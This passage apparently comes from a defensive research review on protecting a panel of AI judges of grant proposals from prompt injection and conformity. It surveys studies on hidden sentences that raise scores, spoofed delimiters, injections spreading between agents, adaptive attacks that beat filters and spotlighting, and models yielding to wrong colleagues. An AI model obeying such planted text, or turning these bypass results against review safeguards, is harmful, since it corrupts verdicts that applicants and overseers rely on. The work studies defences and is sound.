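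On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step if the data required one. A judge with a fixed plan might be unable to follow up an odd claim in a proposal.

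The bigger problem for a panel is that CaMeL protects actions, while a judge's main product is an opinion. Judge A's plan might be to have the quarantined model score the proposal, then recommend funding if the score is above seven and rejection otherwise. If the quarantined model follows the hidden sentence and returns a ten, the program recommends funding. This doesn't violate CaMeL's guarantee, which allows untrusted data to choose between branches already in the plan. Multi-CaMeL could stop the sentence from making A email a rival's proposal to the applicant or rewrite B's rubric, but not from making A give a bad proposal a high mark.

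A stricter guarantee of this kind couldn't fix the problem either. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a property under which changes to untrusted input don't affect what an agent does or outputs. A judge can't have that property, because its verdict is supposed to change when the proposal does.

Multi-CaMeL also covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which a parent agent gives tasks to its children and receives their answers. The researchers leave discussion between equals for future work. In a debate, some part of judge B has to read judge A's reasons. If B's quarantined model reads them, A's message can't change B's plan, but it can still change B's score.

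### One reader for the whole panel

The foundation could have only one model read the raw proposal and give that model no say in the verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes such a design for judging software. An Examiner reads the code and lists facts about it, such as which errors the program handles and what the tests cover, without giving a score or commenting on quality. An Advocate argues for the highest score those facts support, a Challenger argues against it, and an Adjudicator decides after checking the Challenger's claims against the Examiner's list.

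Some of the Challenger's findings trigger automatic limits. For example, if the Adjudicator confirms a serious unhandled failure, the program can't score above 2 out of 5 for robustness, however well the Advocate argues. Wahi's aim was to curb the leniency of a single judge, not to resist injection, and the design has never been run. It would take four model calls instead of one. Wahi also warns that the debate might produce a well-reasoned transcript but the same lenient verdict.

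If the foundation adapted this design and showed the proposal only to the Examiner, it would be harder for the hidden sentence to work. The Examiner's form asks for the sample size, the budget and the results of earlier work, so it has no obvious place for a recommendation to fund. The sentence would have to make the Examiner invent a fact or leave one out. Omission may be the greater danger, since Zhao and colleagues found that injected text changed AI reviews mainly by reducing criticism. A weakness missing from the record can't trigger a limit, and the Challenger can't raise it.

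How well fixed fields work also depends on what the software does when one is missing. In one of Wahi's systems, an automatic optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without scores, and the software filled in a 3 for every missing score. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. In a panel with the same fault, an applicant could turn a very low score into a middling one by making the reader's output unreadable.

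*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested fixed fields on a related task. A model read a small group's opinions on a policy question, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and wrote a statement of the group's consensus. The attack replaced one opinion with injected text. The study measured how often the statement's position (agree, disagree or ambiguous) differed from the one reached without the attack.

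| Defence for Llama 3.1 8B | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspicious opinions | 47.7% |
| The detector, with the other opinions restated in fixed fields | 41.6% |
| Both, with training to count the positions | 20.2% |

A small classifier labelled each opinion's position, and GPT-4.1 nano summarised the reasons as bullet points. The model writing the consensus received only the labels and bullet points.

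These results are weaker evidence about security than they seem. The detector had already removed 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the real opinions, yet almost half of the statements still changed position. The injected text can't have caused most of those changes, because the model never saw it. More likely, the model was bad at working out the majority, which would explain why training it to count helped most. The 6-point gain from fixed fields may reflect easier counting, and the experiment can't show whether restatement would neutralise an injection that the detector missed.

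The full defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero notes that restating an opinion can remove nuance, that the restating model may invent reasons or subtly reframe them, and that an attack could be written to survive the process. A grant proposal would probably lose more than a short opinion, since its merit may lie in an idea that fits no predefined field.

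Giving the raw text to one reader also creates a single point of failure. If the hidden sentence corrupts the record, all the judges work from the same false facts and will probably agree, so the foundation won't see a split vote. If a false record always leads to a wrong verdict and the sentence fools the reader 20% of the time, the panel also fails 20% of the time. In the earlier model, a plain vote among three judges who read the proposal themselves failed 10.4% of the time at that capture rate, or 14.2% with moderately correlated captures. To make the panel safer, the reader would have to be roughly half as easy to fool as an ordinary judge.

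That may be achievable, because a reader that only fills in facts has a narrower task than a judge. Gudiño-Rosero suggests using a private model, or picking one at random from a large pool each time, so that an attacker can't practise on it. The foundation could also have two different models write separate records and send any disagreement to a person. This would double the reading, and both models would still read the same injected sentence.

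A fixed rule can also limit the damage from a bad final judge. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) let a judge overrule the majority answer only if the judge's choice appeared word for word in the source documents and the majority's did not. A separately derived answer could replace both under a similar test. On 300 questions that required combining facts from several documents, the majority vote was right on 46, the same judge without restrictions on 47, and the restricted system on 52. On a separate set of 30 questions, the unrestricted judge got 3 right and the majority 6. These numbers are small and come from a weak model.

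The rule rejects correct answers that paraphrase the source, and the researchers did not test it against injection. It would be easy to abuse in a grant review, where the source document is the applicant's own file. An applicant could get a false claim past the check by writing it in the proposal.

### Replacing suspected judges

Isolation can also start during the discussion. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, built a monitor that reads the messages between agents after each round and estimates which agents are attackers and which are honest agents that an attacker has won over. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker. It keeps the agents that seem to have been won over, but a language model removes the harmful content from their replies.

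In a trial where the defence dealt only with the original attackers, the agents they had already persuaded kept spreading the error. After three rounds, the share of agents giving wrong or harmful output was 11% higher in one type of attack and 30% higher in another than when the defence also covered the persuaded agents. On a panel, silencing A after the first exchange might similarly come too late if B has already adopted A's argument.

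With GPT-4o-mini agents and misleading prompts, the full system raised the accuracy of the majority vote after three rounds from 41.7% to 76.7% on commonsense questions, from 60.0% to 85.0% on academic ones and from 81.7% to 93.3% on school mathematics. With a large Qwen model, accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 16.7% to 86.7%. An older monitor that looked only for attackers reached 68.3%, 81.7% and 93.3% on the three GPT-4o-mini tests, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new distinction. These accuracies are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test had about 60 questions. The full system's lead over the older monitor on the academic questions would therefore be two questions.

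The system used only 7–9% more tokens than an unprotected team. However, it needs labelled attacks for training and at least one round of discussion to analyse before it can act. Many panels have only one or two rounds, and much of the persuasion in earlier experiments happened in the first exchange.

Replacing a judge also works better against a rogue agent than against a hidden sentence. In the foundation's case, the hidden sentence is in the proposal, so A's replacement would read it too. If the monitor replaced A with a copy of B, the panel would have two judges likely to make the same mistakes. If it mistook an honest dissenter for an attacker, it would remove the one judge who had noticed the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested questions with known answers, where it is easier to tell an attacker from a dissenter than in a dispute over a proposal's merits.

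## Trials of quoting, labelling and filtering untrusted text

If all the judges have to read the proposal, the foundation can still mark the applicant's text as quoted material, tell the judges not to follow instructions in it, choose models trained to ignore such instructions, or have a filter delete suspicious passages first. Unlike isolation, these measures let the judges talk to each other.

### How the conventions work

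Spotlighting is a set of three ways to mark untrusted text. Delimiters show where the text begins and ends. The other two change the text itself, either by putting a symbol between the words or by encoding them in a form that a capable model can decode. A harmless sentence from a proposal would look like this:

| Convention | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| No marking | We will interview farmers. |
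| Delimiters | 7f3a9c We will interview farmers. 7f3a9c |
| A symbol between words | We^will^interview^farmers. |
| Encoding | V2Ugd2lsbCBpbnRlcnZpZXcgZmFybWVycy4= |

The judge also needs to be told what the markers mean. The foundation could add to its rubric that everything between them is evidence to assess, and that the judge must not obey any instructions it contains. Some developers also use what they call sandwiching, repeating the task after the untrusted text so that the last instruction the model reads is genuine.

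If the markers never changed, an applicant who knew them could copy them to pass off part of the proposal as the foundation's own words. *MetaPI* (2026) therefore uses a new random marker for every run, so text written beforehand can't include it. *No More, No Less* (2026) does the same with twelve random characters. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this idea on the separators in structured data. Imitation separators misled agents in 31.3–43.3% of attempts, and even inexact copies worked. Randomising the real separators cut the rate to 0–3%.

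*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) used only delimiters because changing the text itself, by inserting symbols or encoding it, would have stopped agents from reading and editing their own files. A judge quoting a proposal marked with symbols would have a similar problem, since it would have to remove them to make the quotation readable.

Instruction ranking trains a model on conflicting instructions from sources with different authority, so that it learns to follow the higher-ranked source. The operator's instructions usually rank highest, and anything in a document ranks lowest.

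None of this guarantees safety. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers every marking scheme that keeps different texts distinguishable, as a useful scheme must. It proves that for any way a model might react to raw text, some possible model reacts to the marked text in exactly the same way. A judge that obeyed nothing inside the marks would be safe, but the proof can't establish whether a real judge behaves like that.

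### Marked text in front of a panel

Hines and colleagues introduced spotlighting in 2024. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew a fixed marking scheme could spoof it.

Plain delimiters have done much worse in later tests. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as payments and travel bookings. The researchers tried four attacks for each malicious goal and counted a success if any worked. The success rate was 54.5% with no defence, 51.5% with delimiters and 29.9% when the prompt repeated the user's task. The 2024 result may be due more to the variants that change the text than to delimiters.

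Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested these conventions on two systems whose panels deliberate about medical cases. In the patient's record, they inserted one passage that argued for a wrong answer, and every agent on the panel read it. One system, MDAgents, gives each case to a single clinician agent or to a team, depending on the case's complexity. The other, MedAgents, has specialists discuss each case until they agree. The researchers used 591 exam questions and eight attacks, of which two gave the model instructions and six used persuasion. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that changed to the attacker's answer.

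| Panel | No defence | Delimiters | Task repeated | Instruction to ignore injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 27.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 62.0% | 55.5% | 61.1% |

Delimiters made almost no difference, and the written instruction helped only the Qwen panels. Discussion wasn't a reliable defence either. The attacks succeeded against a single model 28.7% of the time with Qwen and 52.2% with Llama. In the Llama teams, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without the injected passage and almost two thirds with it. This increase came from the agents' common exposure to the passage. Sakib and colleagues, like Pai, didn't compare discussion with a plain vote, so their results don't isolate the effect of discussion.

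### Messages between judges

Markers around the proposal don't protect judge C if judge B quotes the hidden sentence in its report, because the quotation reaches C unmarked. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this kind of failure "boundary laundering". The foundation has to mark the judges' messages as well as the proposal. It should also use a new random marker for each message, since a judge that has seen a marker can reproduce it.

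Lee and Tiwari tested several defences against self-copying text in messages between agents. Their own proposal, tagging, puts the sender's name in front of each message to show that it came from another agent and not the user. Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%. Delimiters and repetition of the task let nearly all attacks through. Putting a symbol between words stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after the researchers adapted the planted text to it.

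Combining tagging with a second measure worked much better. Tagging with the symbol stopped all the attacks, tagging with an instruction never to alter the user's request let 3% through, and tagging with repetition let 16% through. Tagging may need a second measure because a tag identifies the sender but doesn't specify how the receiver should treat the message. These results come from two GPT models and handwritten attacks, and Lee and Tiwari expect that automatically generated text could get past the defence. They also measured only whether instructions spread, and a tag on one judge's message wouldn't stop another from finding its argument convincing.

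Signing makes the sender's identity harder to fake. The software gives each judge a secret key and uses it to attach a code to every message that judge sends. The receiver's software can check that the message came from that judge and is unaltered. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combined signing with three other measures in a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. A sanitiser checked the format and length of each message and used a classifier to look for instructions. Each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitor watched for unusual communication. Across 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, the four measures together reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

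Signing alone cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but attacks hidden in documents and other outside data still succeeded 43% of the time. The foundation's more basic problem, the hidden sentence in the proposal, is an attack of this second kind. Sanitising alone reduced the success rate of attacks in outside data to 9.5% but left attacks between agents at 31%, although the sanitiser was meant to inspect messages between agents too. The overall figure of 4.2% after the defences is also slightly inconsistent with the figures for the four categories, which average 3.2% under the weights that produce the original 31.2%.

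Paul and Nandy counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role. A judge that gives a weak proposal a high mark is still acting within its role, so this outcome, the foundation's main worry, might not have counted. They also used a fixed set of attacks, and the sanitiser's classifier had a false alarm rate of 2.3%.

A signature proves who sent a message, but it doesn't show whether an attacker has influenced the sender. If the hidden sentence takes control of A, A's software still signs the recommendation to fund. Signing nevertheless stopped many attacks between agents in Paul and Nandy's test, which is puzzling because some of them came from compromised agents that should have been able to sign. *SMSR* (2026) tested signatures on the entries in an agent's long-term memory, and its results are closer to what one would expect. Checking signatures blocked every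 unsigned malicious entry, but signed ones succeeded 93–100% of the time.

Signing messages helps against impersonation. In Cui and Du's experiment, one compromised agent wrote a message that appeared to come from three agents. Software that identified judges by their signatures could have shown the others that a single agent wrote it all.

### A sentence of warning

Becker and colleagues tried a much simpler measure in their debates about false passages. They added one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was 18 percentage points when the agents voted and 28 when the last speaker's answer decided. When only one agent had read a false passage, the warning helped in fewer cases, by 6 to 10 points.

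The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when agents voted and the passage was true or absent. Changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3. The foundation can therefore use such a warning without knowing which proposals are honest. Its judges all read the same file, the condition in which the warning helped most. But Becker and colleagues' agents had no other reason to doubt the passage, while a judge of grant proposals may already expect some exaggeration, so the warning might help the foundation less.

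Becker and colleagues also added a later check, in which an agent listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the other agents had stated their answers. This changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On the moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points for two of the three models.

### Filters

A filter is meant to remove injected text before any judge reads it. In PromptArmor, a separate model checks a document for injected instructions and copies out any it finds. The software then finds the copied text in the document, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. Shi and colleagues reported that PromptArmor missed fewer than 1% of injections when the filter was GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. The false alarm rate was also below 1%, and attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. With the older GPT-3.5 as the filter, it missed about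 16% of injections.

GPT-4.1 worked as a filter even though undefended agents running the same model often obeyed the injections. A model can apparently recognise an injected instruction when that is its only task and still follow it while doing something else.

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used PromptArmor to filter passages before LLM judges rated how well each one answered a search query. English instructions planted in the passages raised the share that gpt-oss-20b overrated from 22% to 69%, and the filter lowered it to 25%. The filter also removed instructions in seven other languages, which a list of forbidden English words would miss. It was less effective against irrelevant text written to look like part of the passage. Even with the filter on, such text led another judge, Qwen3-32B,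 to overrate up to 35% of passages, compared with 26% without an attack. The filter sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text when it found no clear injection.

Another filter, DataSentinel, gives a model a test instruction along with each document and flags the document if the model fails to follow that instruction. Al Masoud and colleagues report that three detection methods, including one based on a similar idea, missed 40–100% of the optimised strings that JudgeDeceiver used against AI judges.

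False alarms are a particular danger for applicants who write about AI security. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a set of harmless texts containing words common in injections and found that existing filters often flagged them because of those words. A researcher applying to study prompt injection would probably quote some attacks, and a filter that deleted the quotations could make a good proposal unintelligible. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, which had succeeded less than 10% of the time without it, but it also cut the model's success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

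Even an accurate filter deletes the evidence that an applicant tried to rig the review. The foundation could keep the original file and have a person check every deletion, which would also limit the damage from false alarms.

### Judges trained to resist

Training models to rank instructions has not made them immune to injection. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted tasks such as advertising a product or sending the user to a phishing site in texts that models had to answer questions about. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions, carried out the planted task 76% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5 and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the models weren't acting as judges, and adding an advertisement to an answer is quite different from changing a verdict.

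Another method, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer replies that follow the genuine instruction over replies that follow an injected one. In Geng and colleagues' tests, a version of it reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 72% to 7%, but the model's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 58%. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, a related model lowered the attack success rate on MDAgents only from 60.9% to 54.7%, and its accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

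*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a reviewer model specifically to resist prompts hidden in papers. An attacker model learned to write injections that raised a paper's rating, and the reviewer learned to prefer its review of the clean paper over its review of the attacked one. The attacker then trained against the improved reviewer, and the cycle repeated. In the test, the system averaged four independent reviews of each of 1,286 conference papers.

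Without an attack, the original reviewer wrongly accepted 30.1% of the papers that the conference had rejected. Injected text raised this to 48.3%. One round of training lowered the rate to 40.5%, and the full training process lowered it to 38.2%. A written instruction to resist injections was less effective, lowering the rate to 43.6%. The training didn't make reviews of clean papers worse.

Xin and colleagues also tested PromptGuard 2, a small detector, and rejected every paper in which it flagged any section. This cut wrongful acceptances to 10.6% but rejected 88.1% of the papers that deserved acceptance. They attribute these rejections to the detector's difficulty telling injections from legitimate text. However, all the papers in this comparison apparently contained injected text, so many of the flags may have been correct, and rejecting those papers could even be right under ICML's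 2026 rules. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on papers without injected text.

A successful injection also made the four reviewers' ratings agree. Xin and colleagues examined the untrained reviewer's ratings in 140 cases where the trained reviewer had resisted the attack. The typical spread of its four ratings fell from 0.88 points to 0.09, and in most cases all four were the same, almost always the lowest score that counted as an acceptance. The written reviews remained as varied as before. The foundation could treat such close agreement as a warning sign, but only if it records the scores before discussion, because discussion tends to produce agreement anyway.

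### Attackers who adapt

Most of the encouraging figures come from tests in which nobody adapted the attack to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one that uses knowledge of the defence and a large budget. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

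Spotlighting and sandwiching were among the 12 defenses. Standard attacks against them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised the rate above 95% for both. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

Geng and colleagues used a cheaper search, in which a small model rewrote the injection in response to the defence's reactions. They averaged the results over 13 sets of tasks, including question answering and summarising:

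| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Task score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer, a filter | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| PromptArmor, a filter | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| SecAlign++, a trained model | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| Attention Tracker, a detector | 0% | 1% | 15% |

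The defences that stopped attacks best also disrupted ordinary work the most. Attention Tracker stopped nearly all attacks, but did so by flagging most harmless documents too. PromptArmor did far worse here than in Shi and colleagues' own tests, where it also withstood adaptive attacks. The planted tasks were different, and the choice of filtering model may also matter, since they found that smaller models filtered less well.

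Applicants usually can't search for a working injection by testing the foundation's own judges, but they could develop one on a downloadable model and submit it once. The injections that Xin and colleagues trained against an open reviewer also worked on closed models not used in the training. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrongly accepted 19.9% of the rejected papers without the attack and 84.1% with it, while GPT-5.4's rate rose from 32.7% to 51.6%. The foundation would make such attacks harder by limiting how often an applicant can resubmit and by not returning detailed scores.

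A model may also be easier to attack when its task is vague. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action open. A judge with a vague rubric may be similarly vulnerable, because it has to decide for itself what the foundation wants.

### Text that contains no instruction

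Marking tells a judge who wrote a passage, which helps when text is disguised as coming from the foundation. It doesn't help against a persuasive sentence in a proposal, because the judge already knows that the applicant wrote it and the foundation has asked the judge to treat the applicant's words as evidence. A judge can follow every marking convention and still believe a false claim. The rewritten abstracts that raised scores in earlier experiments are even harder to defend against, because they may contain nothing false.

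*PARSE* (2026) notes that spotlighting gives no useful signal when planted text imitates the surrounding document. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) describes one such case, a financial report containing a fake analyst's comment that recommends selling a stock. Rewriting the document in neutral language could remove a command, but it would also weaken legitimate expert statements.

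Geng and colleagues planted false information, without any instruction, in texts that a model used to answer factual questions. This attack succeeded 81% of the time with no defence, 82% with PromptArmor and 58% with SecAlign++. In Sakib and colleagues' medical panels, PromptArmor did reduce the average success rate of the eight attacks to between 9.9% and 23.9%. But a note claiming that a team of specialists supported the wrong answer still worked on MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, under whichever existing defence worked best against it.

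Such claims don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a 2026 study by Thornton, who tested eight models on reviewing code with comments that described it as already audited, and found no significant effect on their verdicts. The models could read the code themselves, whereas a judge has much less to check when the claim is about an applicant's reputation.

Sakib and colleagues built their own defence, which runs after the panel has decided. A small model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model checks whether any of those judgments supports the panel's decision. If one does, a third step checks every judgment against the findings alone, and the software deletes those that fail. The panel then decides again. Separating findings from judgments prevents the injected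 note from serving as evidence for itself.

This defence lowered attack success to 3.7% and 4.2% for the two Qwen panels and 7.4% for the Llama panel, with almost no loss of accuracy when there was no attack. The researchers got the idea from asking the models that had followed an injection to check it separately. The models rejected it 84–89% of the time. An attacker who rewrote the text up to five times after seeing the answer still succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence.

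The method also deletes true statements that the checking model can't confirm. On the hardest set of questions, MDAgents with Qwen was right 37% of the time without a note, 83% with a correct note, and 52% when the defence had checked that note. A proposal for new research is bound to contain claims that the foundation's judges can't verify, so the foundation could lose useful information if it deleted them all. And because the method takes the findings as given, it wouldn't protect against an applicant who invented the results of a pilot study.

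## Trials of dissent rules

A judge can read a perfectly marked proposal and still give in to a colleague's argument. The foundation can try to prevent this with rules that keep the panel from agreeing too easily. People often lump these rules together, but they do different things:

| Rule | How it works on the foundation's panel |
|---|---|
| Assigned critic | One judge has the job of attacking the proposal or the panel's first verdict |
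| Instruction not to conform | Every judge's prompt includes an instruction to change a verdict only for a good reason |
| Sealed first vote | Each judge records a verdict before the discussion and must later defend it or explicitly withdraw it |
| Minority report | The losing side's reasons reach the foundation along with the verdict |
| Escalation | A person decides when the judges split |

Critics and instructions change the discussion itself, while minority reports and escalation determine who hears about a disagreement. Sealed votes record each judge's opinion before anyone can influence it. If the foundation counts only those votes, the discussion has no effect on the result, just as in plain voting.

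### Allies and devil's advocates

The psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) describes experiments in which a single ally made people much less likely to conform to a group. Volunteers had to pick the line that matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers followed the actors 32% of the time, but only 5% of the time when one actor gave the right answer, according to the textbook chapter *Conformity* from FORRT. They also conformed less when one actor gave a different wrong answer from the others, in a variation described in Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016).

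Charlan Nemeth, another psychologist, studied whether a group can get this benefit by appointing someone to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant learned that two others shared her preference for low compensation in a case. Another group member argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of people's solutions, and sincere dissent again worked better. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that real disagreement stimulates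 thought, while nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

Language models may not react to sincerity like this, particularly if their prompts don't reveal that a colleague is playing a role. But if C read the proposal and independently decided to reject it, that decision is also evidence against the proposal. An assigned critic's decision to object doesn't provide this evidence, because the critic would have objected to any proposal.

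### One dissenting model

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, ran a version of Asch's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used 400 humanities questions that the model could confidently answer on its own. Before answering, it read messages in which three other models argued for the same wrong answer. It then got 76% wrong, but only 5% when one of the three argued for the right answer instead.

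The benefit of a dissenter depended on where the messages appeared in the prompt. The figures above are for messages inside the user's turn. When the software presented the same messages as Llama's own earlier replies, the dissenter reduced the error rate from 98% to 25%. When it presented them as tool output, the rate fell from 98% to 44%. With three wrong colleagues and one right one, Llama was wrong 13% of the time when the messages were in the user's turn and 60% of the time when they looked like its own. Debate software should therefore avoid storing other judges' opinions as if the judge reading them had written them.

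Stating the right answer without reasons provided 80–90% of the protection, so a list of the other judges' votes might help an isolated judge almost as much as a long discussion. Announcing agreement had the opposite effect. Three anonymous arguments misled Llama on 36% of the questions, and adding a line that all three agreed raised this to 81%. A dissenter makes such a line false, which may explain part of the protection.

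Researchers often attribute this behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy, and blame the training that teaches models to please people. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four families of models with and without that training. The versions without it gave way at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. How often models gave way also varied a lot between families, and Qwen2.5-7B gave way to named colleagues on under 5% of questions.

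The colleagues' messages in this experiment were fixed in advance, so nobody could reply to the dissenter. On the foundation's panel, if the hidden sentence has captured only A, B already has an ally in C. An extra dissenter would matter most if the sentence had captured both A and B, leaving C alone.

### Assigned critics

*DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) gave an AI judge a devil's advocate. A Scorer proposes a score, a Critic looks for faults in it, and a Commander manages the exchange. Kim and colleagues report that this substantially outperformed earlier automatic judges on two standard tests, one of summaries and one of conversations. The length of the debate and the agents' personas also affected the results. *CourtEval* (2025), which adds a Defender to answer the Critic, reports similar success on the same two tests, so the gain doesn't seem to require one-sided criticism. Both tests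 measure the quality of ordinary judging, not resistance to injected text.

DEBATE's Critic argues against whatever the Scorer recommends. If A is the Scorer and the hidden sentence has led it to recommend funding, the Critic argues against funding, as the foundation would want. But if A has resisted the sentence and recommended rejection, the Critic has to look for reasons to fund a weak proposal.

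A critic that always attacks the text avoids this problem. The essay-scoring system in *MADRAG* (2026) has a Skeptic whose prompt forbids it to mention anything good about the essay or to give a score. Such a critic would do little to help an applicant get a higher mark, but it could help a rival who had planted text to get a good proposal rejected. It also has to read the proposal, so injected text could make it less critical. You et al. found that the critics in multi-agent judges are mostly models with a persona prompt, so often only that prompt keeps them critical.

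*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a jury of models with different personas that scores transcripts of AI agents. Developers can add personas, such as a contrarian juror that looks for reasons to disagree with the other jurors. The system links judgments to particular turns in the transcript. Disagreement can trigger another vote, but if the new vote replaces the old one, it may erase the only sign that something was wrong. The paper's tests attacked the agents under evaluation, not the jury, so they can't show whether a contrarian juror would help against injected text.

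A critic also has to speak at the right time. In the false-passage experiments, the verifier listed unsupported claims before the vote, but this never raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the list arriving after the agents had stated their answers, and conclude that a safeguard has to be part of the discussion. Timing can't fully explain the result, because the verifier still changed up to a quarter of the final answers. On moral questions, where it did the most harm, it may have cast doubt on right answers as easily as on wrong ones. The researchers tested it only with one misled agent, when two clean agents could already outvote the error.

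### Instructions not to conform

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, dropped the search for consensus. Their prompt described a debate that included adversaries and told agents to change an answer only if it was clearly wrong. They also replaced the final majority vote with a score based on every round. An answer gained points when an agent gave it, kept it or switched to it, and lost points when an agent abandoned it. Later rounds counted for less. After one round of debate, the accuracy of the four combinations was:

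| Prompt | Majority vote | Score based on every round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the new score. The instruction not to conform added only 1.7 points under a majority vote and 3 points with the new score. On questions about logic and specialist knowledge, the new score worked better with the ordinary prompt than with this instruction. Cui and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge changed their answers more or less at random when told not to conform.

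The scoring rule favours the verdict a judge switches to, which is risky when the switch benefits an attacker. Suppose A backs funding and B and C back rejection. Each first vote is worth 20 points, so rejection leads by 20. If A persuades B in the first round of discussion, the rule moves the score 27.5 points towards funding. A and C keep their verdicts and cancel each other out, so funding wins by 7.5 points. In the experiments, every group combined a weak model with a much stronger one, and agents that switched may usually have been moving to the stronger model's answer. That would justify favouring the new answer, but the justification doesn't apply when a judge switches towards a captured judge's verdict.

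Cui and colleagues tested an attack that cut some agents off from the other agents' messages. Ordinary debates lost up to 20% of their accuracy, while the new system lost almost none. An agent that receives no messages can't be misled by a bad argument, so this test has little bearing on a captured judge.

Instructions of this kind may also work only against the attack their author had in mind. The best of Kumarappan and Mujoo's five defensive prompts reduced Llama's errors by 65 percentage points on the attack it was written for. The reduction was 28 points when the colleagues' messages were bare assertions, and 14 points when the wrong answer came without any colleagues. The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers changed how they read out Llama's answer.

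An instruction can produce disagreement that means very little. In the opinion debates that Qian studied, tone hardly affected the final choices, yet 71–96% of replies expressed strong agreement under friendly instructions and 10–19% under hostile ones. If the foundation tells its judges to be combative, it can't treat a combative tone as evidence of a problem with the proposal.

### Judges that know who gives way

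An alternative is to tell judges which of the others are easily swayed. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues tried this in *Too Polite to Disagree* (2026) with six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model judged whether the user was correct. The models then saw one another's one-word verdicts and could change their own over several rounds. The researchers had already measured how often each model dropped its own answer to agree with a user, and they gave every model a ranking of the others by that rate.

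The best version of the ranking raised the final majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. Without a ranking, accuracy fell as the discussion went on. The smallest Llama model improved most, and influence shifted from the Llama models to the more reliable Qwen models.

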